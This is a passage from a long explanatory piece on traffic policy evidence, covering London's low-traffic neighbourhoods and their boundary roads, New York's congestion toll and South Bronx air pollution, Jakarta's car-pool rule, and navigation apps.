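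The gain depends on having room for the waiting vehicles. If each takes up seven metres, 600 of them fill 4.2 kilometres of lane, or 700 metres at each of six gates. A queue that outgrows its road blocks the junction behind it and delays drivers who are not going to the centre. The controller can then release the queue and overfill the centre, or leave the junction blocked. The same choice arises when a ramp meter reaches its four-minute limit. Perimeter control also cannot hold back trips that begin inside the district.

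Arrivals are rarely equal at every gate, so one queue may overflow while another road still has room. A controller can balance the queues by letting more vehicles in where the queue has nearly filled the road and fewer elsewhere, while keeping the total entering the centre the same. This postpones the first overflow, so the controller can protect the centre for longer, and it spreads the waiting more evenly among drivers from different directions. It does not by itself reduce the number of vehicles waiting. Balancing requires queue measurements from every gate, whereas the basic rule requires only a count of the vehicles inside the centre.

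## London's low-traffic neighbourhoods and their boundary roads

London's boroughs have stopped through traffic on many residential streets by creating low-traffic neighbourhoods (LTNs), groups of streets that drivers can enter but not cross. Bollards, planters or cameras, known as modal filters, block motor vehicles at certain points and let pedestrians and cyclists pass. Drivers can still reach every address, though sometimes by a longer route. According to the University of Westminster's *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London Research Study*, boroughs introduced 72 LTNs between March and September 2020 as part of their response to Covid-19, and about 300,000 people, 4 per cent of Londoners, lived in them. Much of the opposition to LTNs concerns the boundary roads, the nearest roads outside a scheme that might take the diverted traffic.

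### What a model with fixed demand predicts

If the number of trips is fixed, every driver who used to cut through a neighbourhood must use another road. Suppose a neighbourhood lies between two main roads that each carry 11,700 vehicles a day, and four parallel streets cross it. Filters remove 800 through vehicles a day from each street. The 3,200 displaced vehicles split equally between the main roads, so each gains 1,600, or 14 per cent. If only one street had carried through traffic, each main road would gain 400, or 3.4 per cent. These traffic volumes are close to the London averages, so the two results are useful for comparison with real counts.

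Under user equilibrium, some of the drivers already using a boundary road will switch to roads farther out when it slows down. A count on the boundary road can therefore rise by less than the number of vehicles the filters sent there, even if nobody has given up a trip.

### Traffic counts from 46 schemes

Thomas and Aldred (2023), in *Changes in motor traffic in London’s Low Traffic Neighbourhoods and boundary roads*, combined the before-and-after counts that 11 boroughs had published for 46 schemes. Because the pandemic had changed traffic everywhere, they compared each later count with an expected one, based on the trend in central, inner or outer London. Inner London traffic in March 2021, for example, was 81 per cent of its March 2019 level, so they would expect a road there that carried 10,000 vehicles a day in March 2019 to carry about 8,100 two years later.

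| Vehicles per day | Internal roads (412 sites) | Boundary roads (175 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before | 1,780 | 11,706 |
| Mean after | 930 | 11,505 |
| Mean expected from the trend | 1,745 | 11,429 |
| Mean difference from expected | −815 (−46%) | +77 (+0.7%) |
| Median difference from expected | −321 (−32%) | +242 (+4.2%) |
| Sites where the count rose | 109 | 92 |

Traffic fell substantially on many roads inside the schemes. The share of internal roads with more than 1,000 vehicles a day, a common British threshold for whether people can comfortably walk in the roadway, dropped from 58 to 34 per cent. However, traffic on 21 internal roads rose from below that threshold to above it.

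If demand were fixed, traffic on the boundary roads would rise by 1,600 vehicles with four through streets, or by 400 with one. The mean rise was 77, about 5 per cent of the first figure and 19 per cent of the second. Thomas and Aldred conclude that only a small proportion of the missing traffic moved to boundary roads. They did not try to calculate the total reduction, because the result would depend on where the boroughs had put their counters. For example, a driver who passes three counters inside a neighbourhood is counted three times.

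The average is also uncertain, because the changes varied widely between sites. Excluding extreme cases, a quarter of the boundary sites had between 1,000 and 5,000 fewer vehicles a day than expected, and another quarter had between 1,750 and 4,500 more. A rough calculation from that spread gives the mean for the 175 sites a margin of error of about 300 vehicles a day either way, or more if sites around the same scheme tend to change together. The true mean rise could therefore be nearly 400. This is still far below 1,600, so the counts are good evidence against full displacement around neighbourhoods with several through streets, but weak evidence where there was only one.

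The median rise was between 4 and 7 per cent in all of the researchers' sensitivity checks. It was 6.4 per cent on B roads (the middle class of British main road) and 6.5 per cent on boundary roads in outer London, but each figure comes from fewer than 40 sites. The sample is not random because some boroughs published no usable counts. The climate charity Possible obtained the funding for the study, and Thomas and Aldred say it had no influence on the analysis.

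### Trips that disappear

Traffic evaporation is the fall in traffic when drivers respond to a restriction by changing their habits instead of only their routes. Someone may walk to a nearby shop instead of driving to a supermarket, combine two errands in one trip, travel at another time or stay at home. Thomas and Aldred cite an earlier review by Cairns and colleagues that found outcomes ranging from almost complete redistribution to almost complete evaporation. A study of Barcelona streets where the city had taken road space from cars found a pattern similar to London's, with traffic on parallel streets rising by a mean of 0.7 per cent.

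Traffic counts alone cannot establish how much traffic has evaporated. A trip that moves from the morning peak to midday remains in the daily total, but a trip that moves to a road without a counter seems to have disappeared. To distinguish trips that moved from trips people stopped making, researchers also need data on how much people drive.

In *Low traffic neighbourhoods in London cut daily driving among residents by 1.3km*, Gallagher describes a study of four LTNs that the borough of Lambeth introduced in 2020. The researchers linked residents' parking permits to the mileage that garages record at each vehicle's annual roadworthiness test. They compared 2018–2020 with 2021–2023, and used parts of Lambeth at least 200 metres from an LTN as a control. LTN residents' annual mileage fell by 6.4 per cent relative to the control areas, although car ownership did not change. The two groups had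 followed the same trend beforehand, and the fall was similar among households that kept the same vehicle at the same address, so heavy drivers moving away do not fully explain it.

LTN residents cut their driving by more than any detours added to it, although some critics had argued that detours would increase driving overall. But the study did not measure the mileage of people who live elsewhere, who account for most of the traffic that filters are meant to remove. If some residents of the control areas had to drive further to avoid the new filters, the difference between the groups would also overstate the fall in driving among LTN residents.

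### The report that Transport for London did not publish

In 2024 the University of Westminster, where Thomas and Aldred also work, reported less favourable results to Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, from a survey of more than 4,500 people. Reeves (2025), in *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods 'don't reduce car use'*, quotes its finding of no "significant association" between the share of LTN roads in an area and the minutes people had spent using a car in the past week. People in LTNs did cycle more. Huseyin (2025), in *LTNs fail to make people drive less or walk more*, reports that people in areas with more LTN roads used cars less often, but that the researchers saw "only weak evidence" that the LTNs were the cause.

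TfL did not publish the report. *TfL 'buried' LTN report that found no traffic reduction* (Barker, 2025) summarizes an account in The Times, which had obtained emails between TfL and the university. Officials were concerned because the results undercut the mayor's claims that LTNs reduced car use, and they discussed ways to present the results more positively. TfL withdrew the funding in June 2024, a year before the study was due to end. It says the second year's findings offered too little new insight to justify continuing the survey, and that it remains confident LTNs can reduce traffic. Highways News' *TfL accused of suppressing anti-LTN report* reports that a Conservative London Assembly member called this a "cover-up". The campaigner John Stewart argued that the report could have helped councils that introduce LTNs believing they reduce pollution.

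The survey makes it harder to assume that the Lambeth result holds across London, but it does not prove that LTNs have no effect on driving. Time spent in cars varies so much between people and from week to week that a survey of this size could easily miss a 6 per cent fall. TfL's decision to withhold the report is a problem in itself, because TfL (2024) had published a summary of favourable research only a month before the report's date. If an authority publishes mainly the results that support its policy, the public evidence will look more consistent than it is.

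### The same traffic, longer queues

People on boundary roads complain mainly about queues, which a daily count does not measure. Suppose a junction can pass 800 vehicles an hour and already receives that many for two hours every evening. If the median rise of 242 vehicles all arrives in those two hours, the queue reaches 242 vehicles and the last driver waits 18 minutes. If the same vehicles arrive around midday or at night, they delay hardly anyone. The count can even fall while congestion gets worse. A road at capacity cannot carry more traffic, so extra drivers lengthen the queue and may reduce the flow, as on the Twin Cities freeways.

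In *Can mixed-methods help us better understand congestion* (2025), Verlinghieri, Larrington-Spencer and colleagues measured delay around one inner London scheme, which opened in December 2021. They collected Google's live-traffic estimates of driving times 30 times a week and classed a trip as congested if its average speed was below 5 miles an hour. They compared the second half of 2021 with the same months of 2022 and 2023. The last row of the table combines their figures for all the roads.

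| Boundary road | Congested trips before | Congested trips after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| B | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| C, westbound | 0% | 0% |
| C, eastbound | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| D | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| E, south-westbound | 0% | 1.0% |
| E, north-eastbound | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| All | 2.9% | 4.9% |

Two of the roads became much more congested and the others barely changed, so the overall rise of two percentage points describes none of them well. Congestion on road A grew after the LTN opened, even though the borough counted 24 per cent less traffic there in June 2022 than in June 2018. A monitoring report based on traffic volume would have listed that road as a success.

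The filters may not fully explain the increase. The borough had converted a general traffic lane on road A to a bus lane and a cycle lane in 2019–2020, which was too early to explain the later increase by itself. Frequent roadworks nearby could account for some of it, and this comparison had no control roads.

Verlinghieri and colleagues also interviewed 21 residents while accompanying them around the area. Many complained about road A, but nobody mentioned the change on road D, where congestion had increased most. Most participants lived nearer to road A, and the researchers suggest that people notice the level of congestion more readily than changes in it. Complaints, like averages, are therefore an incomplete guide to where the harm is.

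The wider project compared five LTNs with matched control areas. Verlinghieri and colleagues report that congestion on the boundary roads rose significantly in the first year, but that the effect had disappeared by the second and third. They take this as a sign that schemes need time to settle in. Drivers may well have adapted, but the set of schemes being averaged also changed. The scheme dates in *Statistical analysis plan*, by Furlong, Armstrong and colleagues, show that only three were old enough to have third-year data. Lambeth removed one of the others, Streatham Wells, after less than five months. If the newest schemes caused most of the first-year congestion, the average effect could have faded without any driver adapting.

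Buses are a larger gap in the evidence. Thomas and Aldred found that boroughs were much more likely to count vehicles than to monitor bus journey times. A vehicle count gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one person, and driving times from Google do not show whether buses are stuck in the queue or passing it in their own lane. Reeves (2026) reports in *Sadiq Khan praises 'tough choices'* that TfL has acknowledged that LTNs and new bus lanes added to congestion in London.

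### Injuries and air pollution

The evidence on injuries is stronger, because the police have recorded them on every road for many years. Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues (2025), in *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries*, analysed 113 LTNs with data from 2012 to 2024. Injuries inside the schemes fell by 35 per cent compared with the trend elsewhere. Boroughs later removed 27 of the schemes, and injuries there returned to their earlier level, which is good evidence that the filters had caused the fall. The cycling news site road.cc reports that the schemes prevented more than 600 injuries, about 100 of them fatal or serious.

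On boundary roads, the estimated change was −2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5 to +2, which rules out a large average increase. A second study, *Removing Through-traffic on Minor Roads Reduces Road Danger at Junctions* (Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues, 2025), examined parts of the boundary roads separately. At the 790 junctions where a filtered side street meets a main road, casualties fell by 14 per cent, probably because fewer vehicles were turning. Drivers who turn from a side street into a main road, or the reverse, use both, so closing the side street to through traffic can make the main road safer.

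At other junctions on the boundary roads, the change was close to zero (+0.6 per cent), but in outer London the estimate for these junctions was +10 per cent, with an interval from −1 to +22. The increase could be chance, but results for outer London were also less favourable in both the traffic counts and the injury studies.

There is less evidence on air pollution. Imperial College London researchers studied three LTNs in Islington and found, according to the local-government magazine The MJ, that nitrogen dioxide fell by 5.7 per cent inside them and by just under 9 per cent on their boundaries, relative to control sites. Thomas and Aldred caution that these schemes may be unusual or that something particular to Islington may have affected the result. The larger fall on the boundaries is one reason to suspect that the filters were not the only cause.

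### What an average near zero can hide

In *Your questions answered on our LTN report*, the charity Possible replies to critics after discussing their questions with the researchers. It accepts that boundary roads are very busy but argues that LTNs are not making them worse, since about as many had less traffic afterwards as had more. An average change near zero makes it unlikely that most boundary roads gained a lot of traffic, but there are two possible explanations for the differences between sites. The filters may hardly affect any boundary road, with the large rises and falls caused by roadworks, new buildings and other local events. Or the filters may move traffic onto some boundary roads and off others.

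Thomas and Aldred think local events may explain some or all of the variation. One check would be to compare it with the variation over the same months on similar main roads with no LTN nearby. If traffic changes varied more beside LTNs, the excess would be evidence that LTNs affected traffic on individual roads, even if the average change were zero. This would require monthly counts from individual roads, which Barcelona publishes but London did not when Thomas and Aldred wrote.

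If the second explanation is right, the rises and falls in traffic do not cancel out in delay. For example, two boundary roads might have equal capacity and each take 10 minutes to drive when empty, with one full to capacity and the other at 60 per cent. If an LTN adds traffic equal to a tenth of capacity to the full road and removes the same amount from the other, the average count stays the same, but total driving time rises by almost 5 per cent under the Bureau of Public Roads formula. Each driver on the busier road loses about 42 seconds, while each driver still on the quieter one saves about six.

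## Congestion pricing in New York and car-pool rules in Jakarta

New York charges drivers for entering the centre of Manhattan, and many of them have already driven miles on other streets. The toll reduces traffic on those streets too when it leads a driver to take the train, but it adds traffic elsewhere when a driver goes around Manhattan instead. Roads outside the toll zone are therefore complements to the roads inside it on some trips and substitutes on others.

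New York's congestion toll began on 5 January 2025. Car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street between 5 am and 9 pm (from 9 am at weekends) and $2.25 at night (Prajapati, *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, 2026). Drivers who stay on the two highways along the edges of the island pay nothing. According to *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026), 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 per cent.

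### The forecast that traffic would go around

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and spends the money on public transport, predicted before the launch that some traffic would divert. The environmental assessment listed the South Bronx among the places where diversion "would be most pronounced", as quoted in *Congestion Pricing in the South Bronx* by South Bronx Unite, a community group that opposed the toll. Three highways and five bridges surround the area the group represents, and one in five school-age children there has asthma.

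Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*, reports that the planning assessments projected dirtier air along corridors such as the Cross Bronx Expressway because truckers would avoid Manhattan. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling Program* cites a federal finding that the toll would have no significant environmental impact. Both can be accurate if the projected increases in local pollution were small by federal standards.

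In a survey before the launch, 90 per cent of economists agreed that the toll would substantially reduce congestion inside the zone, but most were unsure about its effect on the roads just outside. London's congestion charge had reduced traffic on the untolled roads leading into the centre, while Milan's had increased it on roads that drivers could use to bypass the centre.

### Speeds inside and outside the zone

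Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2026), using anonymized Google Maps trips from the whole metropolitan area. They estimate that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11 per cent. Speeds also rose outside it, especially on roads that drivers heading for the zone often use.

A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), the first draft of the study, Cook and colleagues report that average speed in the zone rose from 8.2 miles an hour to 9.7 within two months. But traffic in the centres of the other cities they examined also sped up that winter. They therefore built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore that had moved in step with New York before the toll.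 Their version describes the speed that city i would have had at time t without a toll as:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + λᵢ · fₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the city's usual level, γₜ is a change that all the cities share, and ε is noise. Other influences, such as winter weather, affect some cities more than others. These are represented by fₜ, and λᵢ is how strongly city i responds to them. The researchers estimated New York's responses from data before the toll and used them to predict its speeds afterwards. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual and predicted speeds. The method fails if New York's responses changed in January 2025 for another reason, or if something else happened only in New York.

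As data accumulated, the estimate for the zone fell from 15 per cent in the first draft to about 10 per cent in slides that used data to June 2025, then rose to 11 per cent in the current version. Some drivers may have returned after the first weeks, or the early estimate may have been too high.

Cook and colleagues used trips from before the toll to calculate, for each stretch of road outside the zone, the share of trips that also entered the zone. If the toll removed a tenth of the trips into the zone and had no other effect, a road with a share of 50 per cent would lose 5 per cent of its traffic and a road with a share of 10 per cent would lose 1 per cent. But drivers who detoured around the zone would add traffic to roads that few zone-bound drivers use, so if detours were the main response, roads with low shares should have become slower.

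In the first draft, speeds rose by 16 per cent on roads with a share above 80 per cent, including the Lincoln and Holland tunnels. The gain shrank as the share fell, to 4 per cent on roads with a share below 20 per cent. This pattern is good evidence that the toll caused the gains, because there is no obvious reason why a general improvement in New York's traffic would be larger on the routes into the zone.

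The 4 per cent figure is less reliable than the 16 per cent figure. Among roads with the lowest shares, highways sped up by 2.5 per cent and other roads did not speed up, so neither type gained as much as the group average. That average weights each road by the distance people drive on it, so it can rise when a larger share of driving is on highways, even if no road gets faster.

Other evidence also mostly suggests that congestion did not increase outside the zone. Regional Plan Association's *New congestion pricing research shows fewer traffic jams and delays* (2025) reports that delays fell on both sides of the boundary. The association, a planning group that had forecast large time savings from the toll, used data from the navigation app Waze to compare traffic jams before and after the launch, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion pricing is cutting traffic jams in New York and New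 Jersey* (2025). In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found that ambulances became faster and found little evidence of displacement to adjacent areas.

*Study finds no parking surge from New York congestion pricing* (Thorpe, 2026) describes a city study of 4,319 block faces, which found that the occupancy of metered spaces immediately north of the zone rose by 7 to 28 percentage points. Occupancy rose in the evening and overnight as well as during the day. Commuters parking there to avoid the toll would have added mostly to daytime occupancy, so the city concluded that they were not the main cause.

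Prajapati, by contrast, reports a 25 per cent rise in traffic on the East River bridges, which he interprets as route substitution. The rise is hard to reconcile with the higher speeds that Cook and colleagues observed on several of those bridges. The paper also notes that the bridges from Brooklyn lead into the zone and are subject to the toll, so they are an unlikely detour.

His main estimate has a similar problem. He compared streets inside the zone with Manhattan streets north of it and found that traffic inside fell by 42 per cent relative to the northern streets. If traffic inside the zone fell by 11 per cent, as entries did, traffic on the northern streets would have had to rise by 53 per cent to produce that figure. Displacement that large would have shown up in the speed data, so the estimate probably reflects which streets had counters, or some other flaw in the comparison.

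The choice of comparison area matters even when the data are good. If traffic moves from the zone to the control streets, the researcher counts the same vehicles twice, as a fall in the zone and a rise on the control streets. If the toll also relieves the control streets, the comparison understates the benefit. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* finds that ignoring spillovers can reverse the estimated effect of the toll on Manhattan's economy. Using other cities as controls avoids this problem, but no other city is quite like New York.

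### Why a small fall in traffic can save a lot of time

Entries fell by only 11 per cent, but Cook and colleagues found that speeds in the Lincoln Tunnel at 3 pm doubled. A small fall in traffic can have a large effect because travel time rises more steeply as a road gets more crowded. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, removing a tenth of the traffic shortens the trip by 0.3 per cent on a road at half its capacity, by 4.5 per cent at capacity, and by 24 per cent at twice capacity.

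Cook and colleagues fitted a similar curve to six of the main entrances to the zone. In their version, speed stays constant until vehicle density reaches a critical level, after which the time per mile rises more and more steeply. They had to infer density from the number of Google Maps users on the road. The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar proportions of their traffic, but the bridge had been on a steeper part of its curve, and speeds there rose by 5 miles an hour more than in the tunnel. Speeds did not change on the Manhattan Bridge, where traffic was already flowing freely at that hour.

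Because the curves are steep, detours also cause more delay where the alternative road is already full. By the same formula, 2 per cent more traffic lengthens the trip by about 6 per cent on a road at twice capacity, but by less than 0.1 per cent on a road at half capacity. The toll's total effect therefore depends on congestion both on the roads that lose vehicles and on the roads that gain them. In New York the largest improvements inside the zone came in the afternoon and early evening, when traffic had been slowest.

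### Three minutes for those who pay, eight seconds for everyone else

Drivers who pay the toll save the most time per trip, but most of the total saving goes to drivers who do not pay it. In the draft slides *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues estimate that 274,000 priced trips a day save a total of 12,780 hours, while 27.3 million unpriced trips save 89,930 hours. Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs* gives lower figures from a later revision: 83,000 hours a week on priced trips and 461,000 on unpriced ones, or about 11,900 and 65,900 hours a day. That is roughly three minutes per priced trip and eight seconds per unpriced one.

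About 85 per cent of the time saved was on unpriced trips, so a score that covered only priced trips would have understated the toll's benefit. Some side-effect penalties proposed for AI would count this spillover against the toll, even though it is beneficial.

For the drivers who pay, the time saved is worth less than the toll. In the slides, the average payment is $7.90 and an hour is valued at $40, so paying drivers lose $1.7 million a day and other drivers gain $3.6 million. A driver would have to value an hour at $169 or more for the time saved to cover the toll. The MTA can spend the tolls these drivers pay on trains and buses.

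These sums leave out people who gave up driving into the zone. If the number of private cars entering fell by 11 per cent, as it did for all vehicles, about 34,000 trips a day disappeared. On the same assumptions, paying the charge and continuing to drive would have cost those drivers about $6 each on net, so none of them should have lost more than that by giving up the trip. The omitted loss is then at most about $200,000 a day, too small to change the result.

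The eight-second estimate is more uncertain. It is less than 1 per cent of a 15-minute trip, and a slight error in the synthetic control would be enough to remove or double it. The increase in speed towards the zone supports the large gains on the roads that feed it, but most of the total comes from small gains farther away. In their first draft, Cook and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1 per cent on trips entirely outside the zone, which they could not distinguish from zero. In the current version, which uses more data, they find that many unpriced trips became faster. The evidence that the toll did not slow these trips on average is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours saved.

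### Nineteen air sensors in the South Bronx

The Bronx was an exception in the first draft. Cook and colleagues estimated that average speeds on its roads fell by 2.5 per cent in the first two months. Bronx residents' trips to the toll zone became 4.5 per cent faster, but their other trips became 3.7 per cent slower. The researchers found no significant slowing on highways, main roads or local streets when they examined each separately, so some of the fall may reflect a shift of driving from highways to slower streets. That shift could itself be displacement if drivers were leaving highways that had filled with diverted traffic. However, the draft slides, which use data to June 2025, show speeds rising in the Bronx too.

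South Bronx Unite has run a network of air sensors with Columbia University's school of public health since 2023. In May 2026, the group and researchers at three universities released an analysis of 19 sensors with complete data for 2024 and 2025. The sensors measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that are harmful to breathe. The average concentration was 0.22 micrograms per cubic metre higher in 2025 than in 2024. In *The Fight for Cleaner Air in the South Bronx*, Barron puts the increase at about 2 per cent.

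The change varied a good deal between sites. Liebman reports in *South Bronx study shows slight increase in air pollution post-congestion pricing* that air pollution readings rose at 12 of the 19 sites. Four sensors near expressways recorded statistically significant increases, the largest of 1.29 micrograms. Two others, one in a community garden, recorded significant decreases. *Congestion pricing takes a toll on South Bronx air quality, report finds* notes that the remaining 13 showed no significant change.

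Alexander De Jesus, who led the study, told Liebman that the researchers had accounted for weather, time of day and season. But all 19 sensors are in the South Bronx, so the analysis compares one year with another and has no comparison site unaffected by the toll. If air across the whole region had been slightly dirtier in 2025, the sensors would have recorded the same rise.

The New York City Health Department tried to deal with this problem in *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026). Its staff monitored six highway corridors and used a seventh site, on the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens, as a control. The Van Wyck is busy and has no parallel alternative, and the environmental review had predicted no change in its traffic. *Health Department to Use New York City Community Air Survey* shows that the department chose the sites before the final results were in. The department's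 analysts used the changes on the Van Wyck, along with weather and seasonal trends, to estimate what pollution would have been at the other sites without the toll.

Researchers found no significant increase in pollution caused by the toll along these corridors. The Brooklyn-Queens Expressway was a partial exception, because one pollutant improved less there than they expected from the control site. They also found evidence that simply comparing years could mislead, since pollution in the summer of 2025 was slightly higher than in previous years at monitors in Connecticut and eastern Long Island, far from the toll zone.

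The department's design is better for identifying the toll's effect, but it relies heavily on one control site, the Van Wyck. If the toll diverted trucks there, the analysts would have expected too much pollution elsewhere and missed part of any harm. If it reduced traffic there, they would have made the opposite error. A few monitors can also miss a hot spot between them, which is South Bronx Unite's main argument for a dense network. Both sides have a stake in the result. The toll's sponsors paid for the extra monitoring, and the department ends its report by praising the programme.

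Studies of the air inside the zone disagree as well.

| Study | Comparison | Fine particles inside the zone | Fine particles outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues, first draft | Sensors in other cities | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| New York City Health Department | Van Wyck control site | No significant effect | No significant increase on the corridors |
| Columbia Climate School | Regional trends, weather and normal variation | About 13% lower | – |
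| Jeffords | Other monitors in the city | Fell more than at the other monitors | Used as the control |
| South Bronx study | The same sensors a year earlier | – | 0.22 µg/m³ higher in the South Bronx |

The 13 per cent figure comes from Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026), and the fourth row comes from Jeffords's *Congestion Pricing and Local PM2.5* (2026). The Health Department estimates that traffic produces about 14 per cent of the city's fine-particle emissions, which allows a rough check on all the figures. If concentrations change in proportion to emissions, 11 per cent less traffic would reduce fine particles by about 1.5 per cent. A 13 per cent fall would require removing almost all the traffic, so the toll is unlikely to explain most of it, even if traffic's share is higher in Manhattan than elsewhere.

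The same check makes the South Bronx result look large. A 2 per cent rise in fine particles, averaged over all 19 sensors, would require about 14 per cent more traffic emissions. Beside an expressway, traffic accounts for more of the pollution, so a smaller increase would be enough. Diverted traffic is therefore a more plausible explanation for the readings at the four sensors near expressways than for the average across all 19.

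### How roads could be faster and the air dirtier

Both sets of findings could be correct, because one concerns speed and the other pollution. Google's average speeds come mostly from cars. A few hundred diverted diesel trucks would hardly change them but could noticeably increase the fumes beside one expressway. A road with spare capacity can also take more vehicles without slowing down, particularly outside the rush hour. And an average for the Bronx could improve while traffic got worse at a few junctions, much as results differed between the boundary roads around one London scheme.

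The rise in particles could also have nothing to do with traffic. Heating, restaurant kitchens, construction and smoke from distant wildfires all contribute, and the Health Department found that particles often do not peak at the same time of day as traffic.

Bridge counts offer some support for diversion. South Bronx Unite found that crossings rose from 2024 to 2025 at eight of ten MTA bridges and tunnels, and fell only at the Queens-Midtown and Hugh L. Carey tunnels, which serve the toll zone. The RFK Bridge, which connects the Bronx with Queens and upper Manhattan, had 360,000 more crossings in 2025, about 1,000 a day. Drivers going around the zone would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary traffic growth combined with a toll that discourages trips into the zone. The group itself says the counts cannot establish the cause, and MTA sources told News 12 New York that no direct evidence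 links the traffic to the toll.

Hourly truck counts on the Bronx expressways from before and after the launch would be the most useful additional evidence. The toll falls by three quarters at 9 pm, so if drivers are avoiding it, the extra trucks and particles should be concentrated in the hours before then. Jeffords found a similar pattern inside the zone, where the relative fall in particles was larger during charged hours. Researchers could also place the same type of sensor beside expressways that nobody would use to avoid Manhattan. If those sensors recorded the same rise of 0.22 micrograms, the toll would not be the explanation. Measuring nitrogen dioxide would also help, because it is a better indicator of traffic than fine particles are. The Health Department found no significant effect of the toll on nitrogen dioxide along its corridors, which is evidence against a large diversion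 of trucks there, though not against a local one.

### The $100 million mitigation fund

Before these results were available, the toll's sponsors committed $100 million over five years to 13 communities at risk from diverted traffic. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $15 billion the MTA expects the tolls to provide for public transport. Hunts Point and Mott Haven, in the South Bronx, receive $23.9 million.

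The largest item there is $15 million to replace diesel refrigeration units on trucks and trailers at the Hunts Point Produce Market. The whole fund also includes $10 million for air filters in schools near highways, $25 million for parks, and services for people with asthma. Cleaner refrigeration units could offset pollution from diverted trucks by cutting emissions from the vehicles that use them. The filters protect pupils only while they are indoors, and parks do little to reduce exhaust.

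South Bronx Unite objects to the details. The refrigeration scheme is voluntary for truck owners, and an earlier city programme replaced only 68 units in four years. Five of the community's approximately 34 schools will get filters, and the group says the selection favoured buildings with newer ventilation systems, which may exclude the schools in greatest need. The planned asthma centre will occupy an existing building in another part of the Bronx. Hunts Point and Mott Haven receive nothing from the parks budget, although they have some of the least green space per person in the city.

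The group also objects more basically that mitigation should never justify adding pollution to a place that already has too much. Under that rule, even a large gain elsewhere could not compensate for a small local increase. Supporters of the toll can reply that total harm falls and that the fund pays those who may lose. However, the payments are based on a forecast of harm and do not change with the monitor readings. Residents therefore do not have to prove what caused their pollution before they get help, but they have no automatic claim to more if the diversion turns out worse than forecast.

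### Jakarta's three-person rule

Jakarta provides the opposite test, because its government removed a restriction. From 1992 the city required cars on some main roads to carry at least three people at busy times. Drivers got around the rule by paying "jockeys" to ride along, some of them mothers carrying infants. In March 2016 police uncovered a ring of beggars who drugged children. The governor then denounced the rule and announced that it would end a week later. Because the reasons had little to do with traffic, the change is useful as an experiment.

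In *Citywide effects of high-occupancy vehicle restrictions* (2017), Hanna, Kreindler and Olken measured travel times by querying Google Maps every ten minutes. After Jakarta's car-pool rule ended, delay on the formerly restricted roads rose from 2.1 to 3.1 minutes per kilometre in the morning peak and from 2.8 to 5.3 in the evening peak. The working-paper version gives smaller increases of 39 and 69 per cent. In both versions, traffic also worsened on roads the rule had never covered and at times when it had never applied.

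Because the announcement was sudden, Hanna and colleagues had only two full days and one afternoon of live data from before the change. They checked the results against Google's predictions of normal travel times, which draw on much longer records, and reached the same conclusions. The evidence for the middle of the day is weaker, because the midday increase on Jalan Sudirman, the main restricted road, disappeared when they compared only the same days of the week. Among the alternative roads, Jalan Rasuna Said became clearly slower, while Jalan Tentara Pelajar, which had been less congested, slowed a little in the evening and may have improved in the morning.

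On a map these roads are substitutes for Sudirman, so with a fixed number of trips, opening Sudirman to everyone should have drawn cars away from them. A simple user-equilibrium model rules out the observed result even if the number of trips can change. In the model, two identical roads connect the same two places, and drivers care only about time. Everybody could already use the unrestricted road while the rule was in force, so nobody would accept a longer trip than that road had offered. In fact, after the rule ended, both roads were slower than the unrestricted one had been.

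One of two explanations Hanna and colleagues offer is that more people drove once the rule ended. In their example, commuters live along a line between the entrances to two roads into the city, and half of them have a car pool. Under the rule, 38 per cent of solo drivers live too far from the unrestricted road for the trip to be worth making. When the rule ends, they all drive. Traffic on the formerly restricted road rises from 0.65 to 1, in the model's units. Some car-poolers who had been using that road move to the other one, where traffic rises from 0.96 to 1. The rule had reduced traffic even on the road it did not cover, because it kept some people from driving at all. Commuters who have a car at work may also use it at lunchtime or later in the evening, which would explain delays outside the restricted hours.

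The other possible explanation is that Sudirman became so clogged that it carried fewer vehicles than before, much like the Twin Cities freeways during their capacity drop, and the excess spilled onto alternative routes. Some transport economists object that a road cannot stay in this state under steady demand, but Hanna and colleagues point out that it can occur during a surge, and the largest delays in Jakarta did come at rush hour. Google's travel times cannot separate the two explanations, but counts of vehicles on Sudirman could help, since its flow should have risen if the main cause was extra driving and fallen if the road had clogged.

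## Navigation apps and adaptive signals: drivers who respond to the optimizer

Google Maps supplied the travel times in the Jakarta study, but the app also changes the traffic it measures, because drivers follow its directions. Adaptive traffic signals create a similar feedback loop. A controller counts the vehicles at a junction and gives a busy approach more green time, which attracts more drivers to it. Both kinds of algorithm optimize for the traffic they observe and can make it worse when drivers respond.

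### Faster routes through side streets

A navigation app usually recommends the driver's fastest route, without accounting for the burden the trip puts on other people. The companies keep their algorithms secret, but Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, assume that the apps answer each request with the best route for that driver, because a company cannot make drivers accept a slower one for the common good. If enough people follow such advice, traffic should approach user equilibrium.

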